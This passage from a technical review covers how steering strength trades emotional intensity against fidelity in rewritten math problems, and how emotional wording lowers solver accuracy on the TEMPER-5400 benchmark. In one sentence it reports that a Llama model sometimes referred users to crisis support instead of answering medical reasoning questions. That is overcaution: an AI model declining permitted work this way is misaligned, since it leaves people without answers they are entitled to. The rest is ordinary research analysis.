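As the steering strength α increases, the logit of "lonely" keeps rising, but its probability peaks at about 0.27 near α = 3.1 and then falls because the logit of "sorrowful" rises faster. At α = 6, the model writes "sorrowful" seven times out of eight. It will do much the same at similar gaps, so the text becomes repetitive.

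The number survives stronger steering because it starts out much more likely than the alternatives. The chocolate exercise contains three numbers. If each is as likely to survive as "5000", all three survive in 93% of rewrites at α = 4 but in only 35% at α = 6. In this example, steering is useful up to about α = 4.

### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that this pattern holds generally in a simplified language model. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate groups of words, one per concept, and every context contains words from only one group. A word is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from any other group. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly, and the steering vector is the difference between two average hidden states, as in the basic recipe.

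Under these assumptions, the gain of a word is, apart from a constant shared by all words,

gain = average ln(probability after contexts with the concept) − average ln(probability after contexts without it)

As the steering strength α increases, a word's probability rises as long as its gain is above the probability-weighted average across all words. Steering keeps raising this average, so nearly every word's probability eventually falls, and only the words with the highest gain keep becoming more likely. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, which leaves a range of α where the concept is prominent and the model still has several words to choose from. The peaks also depend on the context, so the best α differs from prompt to prompt.

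As steering strength increases, the probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. According to the paper's commentary, most other concepts return to their unsteered probabilities at extreme strengths, but in the paper's formula their probabilities fall to zero.

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the loss on ordinary text. Near α = 0,

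increase in loss ≈ ½ × (variance of the gains) × α²

In the three-word example the variance is 0.08, so the formula gives 0.04α². At α = 0.5 that is 0.010, close to the true increase of 0.012. At α = 4 the formula gives 0.64 but the true increase is 2.05, so it is accurate only for weak steering. When steering is weak, doubling α roughly doubles the gain in sadness but quadruples the damage, so a small amount of steering adds sadness with little damage.

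Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always hurts performance. This follows from their assumption that the model already predicts its training text perfectly, so any change makes its predictions worse. But a sad rewrite is supposed to differ from ordinary text, so part of the extra loss comes from the intended change of tone.

Real transformers differ in that they rescale the last hidden state to a standard size before scoring the words. If α is very large, the vector outweighs everything else in the hidden state, and the scores depend on it alone. The model then makes the same predictions for the exercise about chocolate as for the one about marbles, and the loss stops rising.

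Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and 12 concepts, including joy and depression. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose in a U-shape as the steering strength α moved away from zero, then flattened. The probabilities of most words related to the target concept rose and fell as predicted. At α = 200, the likeliest next words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

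The predicted S-shaped curve was less reliable. The test used 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at each strength, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false", with cleaner curves for joy than for lying. In one failure, weak steering toward evil made a small Gemma model write words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil until it received stricter instructions.

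The judge also had to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. The joy score therefore doesn't measure readability, so the curve can't show when to stop increasing the steering strength.

### What readers noticed

The best evidence for setting the steering strength is the human study by Diallo and colleagues, in which 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings. The researchers steered a version of Llama-3-8B at all layers, using eight strengths for each of six emotions. The 19 prompts asked for texts such as a fairy tale or a comparison of coffee and tea. Each participant read the answers to one prompt in random order. The table gives the average rating of the target emotion on a scale from 0 to 7.

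| α | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 3.46 | 1.34 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.96 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.11 | 2.92 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.28 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 3.68 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.83 | 3.54 |

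Surprise started at 1.47 and ended at 1.18. The other five rose over most of the range, which makes α a more gradual control than the loss weight λ.

The participants also rated how comprehensible each text was, again from 0 to 7:

| α | Anger | Disgust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.91 | 5.83 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 5.66 | 5.70 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 5.58 | 4.97 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 5.16 | 4.66 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 5.00 | 3.47 | 4.90 |
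| 0.35 | 4.10 | 2.77 | 4.11 |

Joyful and sad texts stayed clear at higher steering strengths than the others, and were only slightly less clear at the highest. The declines in clarity for surprise and disgust were among the steepest. Steering toward surprise made the texts harder to follow without making them more surprising.

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, because the texts become less clear above that. This is cautious, since at 0.15 anger, disgust and fear have risen only about a third as far as they eventually do, and none of the three averages more than 2.2 out of 7. At 0.25, fear reaches 4.03 and comprehensibility is still 5.22. Joy has much less room to rise with stronger steering, because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful.

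The effect sizes in the abstract are values of partial η², the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The values of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear are easy to misread because they appear in a sentence about moderate steering strengths, but they measure the effect of which emotion the model was steered toward. The values for steering strength are 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear, compared with 0.488 for comprehensibility. This comparison slightly understates how well steering changes emotion, because nearly every vector makes texts less clear, while only some make them more disgusting.

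### How well automatic scores tracked people

Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with the DistilRoBERTa classifier. For each emotion, they correlated its average score with the average human rating across the eight strengths:

| Emotion | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 0.971 |
| Joy | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 0.157 |

The mean correlation between the classifier's scores and the human ratings is 0.776. This measures agreement about emotion, although the abstract presents it as agreement about text quality. Each correlation rests on only eight pairs of averages, and any two curves that rise steadily will correlate strongly. At the highest strength, the classifier's scores for disgust, fear and joy were close to the maximum of 1, while the average human ratings stayed below 5 out of 7. The classifier can therefore show that a text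 is getting more fearful, but not how fearful a reader will find it.

A judge model's comprehensibility ratings began to fall at about the same strength as the human ones. Two simple statistics can serve as a similar warning: *lexical density*, which is the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and the variety of the vocabulary. A program can calculate both quickly for thousands of rewrites. For most emotions, they stayed fairly stable up to a strength of 0.15 to 0.2. However, lexical density rose for joy at high strengths.

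Neither people nor programs checked whether the content stayed the same. The published examples suggest that it changes well before the text becomes hard to read. When asked to describe a typical family day in the 1980s, the unsteered model writes about bacon and toast, spaghetti and board games. With anger steering at a strength of 0.2, the children are "forced to wear the same clothes every day" because their parents can't afford new ones. Angry texts at this strength still scored 5.58 for comprehensibility.

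### Similarity to the unsteered reply

EmoVec, the method in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, comes with a test of how far steering changes the content of a reply. GPT-4o rated the emotion in each reply from 0 to 100. Two further scores compare the steered reply with the model's unsteered one, first by sentence-embedding similarity and then by GPT-4o's judgement. These are the averages over eight emotions for Qwen2.5-7B:

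| α | Emotion | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The emotion score starts high because the scenarios already call for emotion. The first step adds only 3 points of emotion and loses 9 points of similarity, while the last step adds 8 and loses 10. Some of the first step's loss may be the random variation mentioned in the previous section. If two unsteered replies scored 92 for similarity to each other, steering would account for only about one of the 9 points.

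Some emotions did not follow the average pattern. On Llama 3.1-8B, disgust scored 61.6 at α = 5, dropped to 54.2 at α = 10 and rose to 63.1 at α = 50. On a larger Qwen model, trust ended slightly below its unsteered score.

The paper states that even strong steering doesn't make the text repetitive or incoherent. Its example is the sadness score on the larger Qwen model, which rises from 63.9 at α = 5 to 91.2 at α = 50. A high emotion score can't establish this, because the incoherent rewrites at high λ also scored high. GPT-4o's ratings also agreed least with human ratings for sadness, with a correlation of 0.57 compared with an average of 0.75.

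The similarity scores are better evidence, since pure gibberish would be unlikely to score 0.80 against a coherent reply. They support the claim that the text doesn't turn into gibberish, at least for Qwen2.5-7B on average, but they don't show that its content is preserved. GPT-4o scored whether the facts and intent stayed the same, and a drop to 76.8 on that measure would be far too large for a mathematics exercise.

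### Counting lost words in speech

Speech is a stricter test of whether steering preserves content, because the words should not change at all. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat a neutral recording in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. They steered the models by multiplying the activity of selected neurons by 1 + α, instead of adding a vector.

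The measure of lost content is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original

Two automatic judges checked whether Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's voice matched the target emotion. The table gives the change in percentage points for each judge.

| α | Emotion match, first judge | Emotion match, second judge | Word error rate | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
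|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 19.0% | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 19.3% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 20.7% | 4.00 |
| 1.0 | +4.3 | +3.6 | 29.7% | 3.99 |
| 2.0 | +8.9 | +20.7 | 203.7% | 3.91 |

At α = 2, the model's output for a ten-word sentence contains about 20 errors on average. At most ten of these can be wrong or missing words, so the model must be adding at least ten extra words on average. A few very long outputs could account for much of the average, but the model has clearly stopped repeating the sentence. The voice still sounds almost as natural as before, so a check of sound quality would not detect the problem.

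Zhao and colleagues recommend strengths of 0.3 to 0.5, which keep the error rate close to its starting level but bring only a very small benefit, of two percentage points or less. Twenty listeners compared recordings at α = 1 and preferred the steered one in 62% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 27%, so people do notice the difference. However, the error rate at that strength rises by more than ten points.

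Multiplying the activity of randomly chosen neurons at α = 1 raised the error rate by 3.5 points, a third of the increase with the emotion neurons. This suggests that some of the errors come from disturbing the model, whichever neurons are changed. When people, rather than a classifier, picked the successful recordings used to find the emotion neurons, the increase with those neurons halved to 5.6 points and most of the gain in emotion remained. Choosing example texts carefully might improve an emotion vector in the same way.

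### Why α differs between papers

The studies in this section use very different numbers:

| Study | Strengths | What α multiplies | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* | 0.005 to 0.05 | Unit vector × length of hidden state | All layers |
| Diallo and colleagues | 0 to 0.35 | Unscaled difference vector | All layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 to 2 | Activity of selected neurons | Many layers |
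| *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* | 5 to 50 | Unit vector | Last layer |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Up to 200 | Unscaled difference vector | Usually one middle layer |

For methods that add a vector at one layer, the size of the push relative to the hidden state is easier to compare:

c = α × (length of v) / (length of h)

Suppose the hidden states have a length of 50 and the unscaled vector has a length of 8. With α = 1, adding the unscaled vector moves the hidden state by 16% of its length. Scaling the vector to length 1 first reduces the change to 2%. If the program then multiplies this unit vector by the length of the hidden state, the change is 100% of that length.

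The number of layers also matters because the pushes add up. One of the small models in the first study has 24 layers. If its hidden states had the same length throughout, a push of 0.05 at every layer would add up to 1.2 times that length.

The size of the push relative to the hidden state, c, matters because the model rescales the hidden state before scoring the words. If the push is at right angles to the hidden state, rescaling shrinks the original part to 1/√(1 + c²) of its size, which is 0.98 at c = 0.2, 0.89 at c = 0.5 and 0.45 at c = 2. With steering at the last layer, the gap between the score of "5000" and the scores of competing words shrinks by the same factor, even before counting any increase in the sad words' scores.

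Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that unscaled values can be misleading. They steered Qwen3 models of several sizes toward concepts such as Paris. The unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's length, with no consistent relation to model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer at a fixed α, but this trend disappeared when the researchers scaled the steering vector to the hidden state's length and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before testing on another.

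With scaled pushes, the effect peaked at low or intermediate strengths and then declined. The best layer was about 80% of the way up in every Qwen3 model tested this way, higher than the starting range suggested in the previous section. The tests measured only how likely the model was to name the concept next, so late layers may have had an advantage that they wouldn't have in a full rewrite.

Scaling makes steering strength comparable across models, but some emotions are still harder to steer than others. In Choi and Weber, for example, the angry sentences came out garbled.

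### Finding the bend

The disgust ratings from the human study show what to look for. This table gives the change from each strength to the next:

| Step in α | Change in disgust | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.15 | +0.66 | −0.17 |
| 0.15 → 0.20 | +1.23 | −0.73 |
| 0.20 → 0.25 | +1.33 | −0.31 |
| 0.25 → 0.30 | +0.06 | −1.19 |
| 0.30 → 0.35 | +0.26 | −0.70 |

Up to a steering strength of 0.25, each increase raises disgust more than it lowers clarity. The next increase lowers clarity by more than a point and adds almost no disgust, so the trade-off worsens after 0.25. For a rewriter, the second measure should be fidelity to the original text instead of clarity, and the trade-off may worsen at a lower strength.

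A procedure for one emotion and one layer could look like this:

1. **Scale the push.** Express the strength as a share of the average length of the layer's hidden states, as *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) does when steering how certain a model sounds.
2. **Find the upper limit.** *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) automates this with a search for the highest strength at which a judge model still finds the text coherent. The limit depends on the judge, and smaller judges generally set it lower. Another warning sign is that two different exercises start to produce the same rewrite.
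3. **Sweep the range below it.** Rewrite the same 100 exercises at six to eight strengths, including zero, without retries. Add a few runs with a random vector of the same length. If these do as much damage as the emotion vector, the size of the push is the problem and a cleaner vector won't help much.
4. **Score intensity and fidelity separately.** The fidelity checks are the same as for choosing λ. Compare two unsteered rewrites of each exercise as well, to see how much the scores vary without steering.
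5. **Plot one against the other.** Put intensity on the horizontal axis and fidelity on the vertical one, with a point for each strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) has a similar plot, with fluency in place of fidelity, for steering a model toward seven types of question. For five types, the target score first rises while fluency stays high, and fluency drops later. For the other two, the first phase is less clear, so some emotions may have no strength that is nearly free.
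6. **Stop before the bend.** The curve shows an average, and some exercises will break earlier. If the application has a maximum error rate, that limit takes priority even when it comes well before the bend.
7. **Test the chosen strength on new exercises.** A strength that looks best on the first 100 may owe part of its lead to chance. If the rewrites are too mild, try a better vector or add an instruction in words before raising α.

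## How emotional rewrites affect a model that has to solve the problem

A faithful rewrite of a problem has the same correct answer as the original, so any change in a solver's accuracy must come from the wording. Dokme and colleagues built the TEMPER-5400 benchmark to measure that change.

### The benchmark

TEMPER-5400 starts from 900 problems: 400 from GSM8K, 300 easier arithmetic exercises from MultiArith, and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each problem is rewritten in six emotions, and a model that saw only the emotional text produced a neutralized version of each of the 5,400 rewrites.

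Eighteen models answered every version of the problems, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt asking them to think step by step. The smallest was a Llama model with one billion parameters, and the newest was GPT-5.4. The plain prompt forbids explanations only for the science questions, so the models could still write out their arithmetic.

The benchmark keeps the rewrite with the lowest BERTScore from up to five that passed the content check, so it probably shows a larger effect than a typical rewrite would. Selecting this way also favors rewrites with undetected errors, since changing a fact tends to lower BERTScore too.

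The inflation seems modest. The candidates' scores were within 1% to 3% of each other. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote only one version per problem and emotion, so there was no selection. Four solvers lost 3.1 points on its GSM8K rewrites, compared with 3.0 to 3.5 on those from the trained rewriters, so the loss also doesn't depend on the trained rewriters.

### Accuracy by solver and emotion

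The table gives average accuracy in per cent with the plain prompt.

| Solvers | Problems | Original | Emotional | Neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open models | GSM8K | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| 12 open models | MultiArith | 86.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| 12 open models | ARC-Challenge | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| 6 frontier models | GSM8K | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| 6 frontier models | MultiArith | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
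| 6 frontier models | ARC-Challenge | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 |

Emotional wording lowers GSM8K scores by 5.1 points for the open models and 2.3 points for the frontier models. Step-by-step prompting reduces the open models' drop to 4.2 points but leaves the frontier models' drop about the same.

Dokme and colleagues summarize the effect as a loss of 2 to 10 points, but some solvers' losses fall outside that range. Llama 3.2-3B lost 11 points on MultiArith, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on ARC-Challenge. The losses of GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 are not statistically significant.

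A few unclear problems could produce losses this small. In *VeRA* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, which suggests that roughly 2.1% have flawed text or a wrong official answer. At that rate, about 50 of the benchmark's 2,400 GSM8K rewrites would come from flawed problems, while GPT-5.4's loss of 1.2 points corresponds to only 29 rewrites. A problem that a solver misses in every version doesn't affect the loss, but a solver may read an ambiguous problem as expected in the original and differently in the rewrite.

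No leading model of late 2026 was among the eighteen solvers.

The next table gives the average loss in percentage points for each emotion, across all eighteen solvers with the plain prompt.

| Emotion | GSM8K | MultiArith | ARC-Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 6.1 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Fear | 6.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Anger | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
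| Surprise | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Joy | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

How clearly each emotion comes through doesn't explain this order, since joy does the least harm even though workers in the human evaluation always recognized it. Anger, which they often missed, may still rank low partly because it was weakly expressed.

### Newer tests

Emotion seems to affect accuracy more when it is written into the problem than when it is added alongside it. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Llama 3.3-70B and a DeepSeek model, on GSM8K. Adding a short emotional sentence before, within or after an unchanged problem changed accuracy by less than two points. Rewriting the problem itself in an emotional tone lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

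Averaged over the four models, rewrites expressing fear, disgust or sadness lowered scores by about three points each, and those expressing anger or happiness by about two. This order is close to the one in TEMPER-5400, except that surprise lowered scores by more than seven points. Zhao and colleagues report neither a content check for these rewrites nor a neutral paraphrase for comparison, so some of the rewrites expressing surprise may have changed the problem.

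*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects from placing emotional sentences next to unchanged questions. On GSM8K, a small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 83% to 77%, while Llama 3.1-8B rose from 44% to 55%. The rise is hard to trust because the same Llama model solved 84% of the original GSM8K problems in TEMPER-5400. Its low starting score may come from strict matching of the answer format, in which case the emotional sentence could have changed the format more than the reasoning. On medical reasoning, Llama fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

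Tone may affect a model's accuracy less when the model writes out its reasoning. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) put flattering, polite, rude or threatening sentences before 570 multiple-choice questions and allowed only a letter as the answer. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with a neutral prompt and 71.2% with a threat. A follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the same model scored between 86.2% and 87.0% in all seven tones. The two experiments used different sentences to set the tone, which may have contributed to the difference in results. Tone still affected the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens per answer with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one.

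The test with the most recent solvers uses spoken questions. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 353 tasks rewritten in a frustrated tone. The frustrated wording changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +2.6 points. The models often noticed the tone, labelling 40% to 75% of these recordings as frustrated. The paper calls this genuine robustness, but it counts only accuracy changes of more than five points. By that standard, the frontier models in TEMPER-5400 are robust too. The frustration was also mild, and it is closest to anger, one of the less harmful emotions in that benchmark.

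Emotional rewrites may affect a model more when the question has no fixed answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) found that signs of distress made five of six models, including GPT-5.5, more likely to endorse a user's premature decision. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change.

### Emotion, rewording or vivid detail

An emotional rewrite is also reworded, usually longer and often strange. Dokme and colleagues ran several controls to separate these effects.

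For the main control, DeepSeek-V3 padded each original problem with neutral filler. The frontier models scored 96.6% on the padded GSM8K problems and 96.5% on the originals. The open models fell from 78.6% to 77.3%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one on emotional text. Averaged over all the solvers, neutral filler has little effect on accuracy.

The four largest open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, don't fit this conclusion. On GSM8K they lost 2.3 points with the neutral paraphrases and 3.0 with the emotional rewrites, so most of their loss may have nothing to do with emotion. The samples are small, and a loss of 2.3 points is about nine problems out of 400.

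The paraphrases also keep the original sentences largely intact and insert words such as "initially" and "exactly", whereas an emotional rewrite rebuilds the sentences. The neutralized texts are a better control for the effect of this rebuilding. The open models score 1.2 points lower on them than on the GSM8K originals, although errors made during neutralization could explain some of the drop.

The length that emotional rewrites add explains little of the loss. When Dokme and colleagues compared emotional rewrites with paraphrases that had grown by the same proportion, scores on the emotional rewrites lost between 2 and 5 points, while scores on the paraphrases changed by no more than about 2 points in either direction. In another analysis, 286 of 1,675 failures occurred on emotional rewrites that were no longer than the original. On GSM8K, the loss does grow with the length of the original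 problem, from 2.5 points for problems under 30 words to 7.7 for those of 80 to 120 words, but the longer problems are also harder in their original form.

To test whether any unusual style would have the same effect, they gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the faithful versions of the archaic and bureaucratic rewrites mentioned earlier, along with a third style, "gross but neutral":

| Style | Loss in accuracy |
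|---|---|
| Archaic, with Shakespearean vocabulary | None |
| Bureaucratic, with legal phrasing and many clauses | None (a gain of 0.27 points) |
| "Gross but neutral", with decay and grime but no emotion words | About 3.5 points |
| Emotional, for comparison | About 3 points |

The archaic and bureaucratic results rule out strangeness as a general explanation. Emotion itself is also doubtful as the cause, because the "gross but neutral" rewrites, which describe filth flatly, lower accuracy at least as much as openly emotional ones. Dokme and colleagues call both kinds of text "affectively loaded". A simpler explanation is that vivid, irrelevant detail distracts the solver. That would fit the high losses for disgust, since disgusted rewrites are full of such detail. A useful further control would be vivid but pleasant text, such as an exercise set among flowers and fresh bread. If this also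 lowered accuracy, the effect could be explained without disgust or emotion.

### Higher loss weights

Solvers also do worse as the loss weight λ rises, even on rewrites that the automatic judges rate as faithful. The table shows the average loss of four small solvers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| λ (EMO100) | Rewrites judged faithful | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5,400 | 2.8 |
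| 10 | 5,116 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 4,175 | 13.8 |
| 60 | 3,719 | 15.6 |
| 70 | 3,302 | 17.5 |
| 80 | 3,441 | 17.4 |

The starting point is less certain than it appears in the table, because the four solvers' results at 0.02 are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for the full benchmark, which combines rewriters with several weights. For the same solvers, the main results give an average loss of about 3.6 points, not 2.8. The increase is large from either starting point, but emotion may not cause all of it.

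Undetected errors could account for a lot. The four solvers answer about 87% of the original problems correctly. If they always fail on a broken rewrite, errors in 17% of the surviving rewrites would explain the entire rise:

0.17 × 87 points ≈ 14.8 points

At λ = 70, that would be about 560 of the 3,302 rewrites that passed the filter. The filter had already removed about 2,100 rewrites, so it would have had to miss roughly one broken rewrite in five. This is possible, because the judges do miss changes of meaning in texts that keep all their numbers, but it would be a high miss rate for a filter that starts with a strict judge.

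The set of surviving problems also changes with λ. Short problems probably survive more often because they have fewer numbers and relations to damage. They also show smaller losses, so having more of them would hide part of the effect rather than create it. The more harmful emotions could make up a larger share of the surviving problems, but even disgust causes an average loss of only 6.4 points in the benchmark.

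Length and fluency are other possible causes. Among rewrites of roughly the same relative length as those in the benchmark, the loss rises from 4.5 points at λ = 10 to 11.4 at λ = 70, which is still steep but less than in the full set. Poor fluency can also make a text hard to follow even when it contains all the necessary information, and Dokme and colleagues give no fluency scores for the weights between 10 and 80. Stronger emotion probably makes these problems harder, but its own effect is likely smaller than 17.5 points.

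Within the benchmark, intensity matters much less. When a solver had answered the original problem correctly, accuracy was 92.9% on the tenth of rewrites with the lowest classifier confidence and 89.9% on the tenth with the highest. Part of this gap may come from a different mix of emotions in each group.

### How solvers go wrong

In one GSM8K problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours, then turns around and drives east for 8 hours, both at 18 miles per hour. The task is to find how far he is from his house. He drives 5 × 18 = 90 miles west and 8 × 18 = 144 miles east, so he ends up 144 − 90 = 54 miles from home.

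In the disgusted version, Elvis has to "slobber his way back east for another revolting 8 hours". This version keeps both directions, both times, the speed and the question, but Qwen2.5-3B answers 234, the total distance driven (90 + 144). It answers correctly when given the original, the neutralized text or the neutral paraphrase. The paraphrase is slightly longer than the disgusted version, so length doesn't explain the error.

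Other failures in the paper are less convincing. In an exercise about a school drill, children stand 8 in a row, with 7 rows for each of 5 schools, for a total of 8 × 7 × 5 = 280 children. The frightened version has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools", and Llama 3.1-8B multiplies only 8 by 7 to get 56. That is the natural answer to the rewritten text, so the mistake came from the rewriter, although Dokme and colleagues present it as a step the solver skipped.

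Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,866 reasoning chains from four small solvers by type of failure. In each case, the solver had answered the original problem correctly and the emotional version wrongly. Claude classified failures on the other versions in the same way. The table shows the percentage of failures of each type.

| Type of failure | Original | Neutral paraphrase | Neutralized | Emotional |
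|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver weakens or misreads a condition ("constraint degradation") | 37.7 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 49.0 |
| Other wording distracts it from a key number or fact ("attention competition") | 4.5 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 30.0 |
| It stops too early ("premature completion") | 6.7 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| Other | 51.0 | 22.1 | 16.0 | 12.4 |

Misread conditions are the most common type of failure in every rewritten version, so they seem to result from rewriting in general. Distraction is the only type that is clearly more common with emotional text. It is 2.2 times as common as in failures on the neutral paraphrases, which is a fairer comparison than the one Dokme and colleagues emphasize, 6.7 times as common as in failures on the originals. Distraction accounts for 40% of the failures on disgusted rewrites, more than for any other emotion, which again suggests that vivid detail plays a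 part. The classification may be biased, however, because a judge model may be more likely to attribute a mistake to distraction when the exercise contains words like "putrid".

### Hidden-state distances

Emotional wording also changes how solvers represent a problem. Dokme and colleagues averaged the final-layer hidden states for each version in four solvers and measured their *cosine distance* from the original, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The averages were:

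| Version | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Fear | 0.262 |
| Disgust | 0.260 |
| Surprise | 0.215 |
| Joy | 0.207 |
| Sadness | 0.190 |
| Anger | 0.186 |
| Neutralized | 0.069 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.036 |

Emotional versions are about three times as far from the original as neutralized ones and about six times as far as neutral paraphrases. The two most harmful emotions produce the largest shifts. Dokme and colleagues take this as a sign that emotion interferes with the solver's representation of the problem.

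The other emotions fit less well, because joy shifts the hidden states more than sadness does but causes less than half the loss in accuracy. Some shift is also unavoidable, because the hidden states have to represent the tone as well as the mathematics. The paraphrases are close to the originals partly because they repeat most of the originals' words. Showing interference would require changing the hidden states back and checking whether the solver then gets the right answer.

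### Neutralization as a repair

If emotional wording causes errors, a system could neutralize each message before passing it to the solver. Dokme and colleagues report that this repairs 70% of the failures, or 4,488 of 6,388. The figure counts only problems that a solver got right in the original version and wrong in the emotional one. It leaves out problems that the solver got right in the emotional version but wrong after neutralization. Some of the repaired failures might also have disappeared with any other rewording.

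Average accuracy takes both gains and losses into account:

share recovered = (neutralized − emotional) / (original − emotional)

Neutralizing the emotional text recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points that the open models lost on GSM8K, or 76%. For the frontier models, it recovered only 0.8 of 2.3 points, or 35%. GPT-5.4 gained nothing, scoring 95.8% on both the emotional and the neutralized versions.

Errors in the rewrites may explain why the strongest solvers recovered poorly. If the emotional version has changed the problem, the neutralizer can't restore it because it doesn't have the original. The neutralizer can also add errors, at a rate of about 2%. A strong solver makes few reasoning mistakes, so a larger share of its wrong answers would come from altered problems. On MultiArith and ARC-Challenge, the frontier models recovered about 80% of their losses, perhaps because those problems contain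 fewer relations that a rewrite can damage.

The benchmark also favors the neutralizer, because the same trained models wrote the emotional texts and neutralized them. The neutralizer was therefore working on a familiar style, whereas messages from real users would be less predictable.

An alternative that takes less compute is to tell the solver to disregard the tone. Dokme and colleagues gave eight solvers a system prompt containing the words "Ignore any emotional, dramatic, or non-functional language". The table compares the losses on emotional text with the share that neutralization recovered.

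| Solver | Recovered by neutralization | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71% | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 4.24 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 2.17 | 3.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 125% | 2.02 | 3.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 109% | 2.78 | 4.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86% | 2.44 | 4.87 |

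The instruction nearly eliminated the loss for Mistral-Small and reduced it slightly for Llama, but increased it for five of the eight solvers. Neutralization recovered at least 44% of the loss for every solver, and values above 100% mean the solver did slightly better on the neutralized text than on the original. The table gives only differences, so a larger loss could also mean the instruction improved accuracy on the originals more than on the emotional versions.

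Neutralization is therefore most useful for small open solvers, which lose several points to emotional wording. For a frontier model, the 2% chance that neutralization alters the problem is about as large as the loss from emotional wording.

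## How steering affects the steered model's own reasoning

The previous section described how a sad exercise can mislead the model that reads it. Steering, in which a program pushes a model's hidden states toward sadness, may also make the model reason worse, even when the exercise is neutral. Worse reasoning could make a steered model's rewrites less faithful, because the model has to understand that 5,000 bars is a daily figure to keep that meaning in a sad version.

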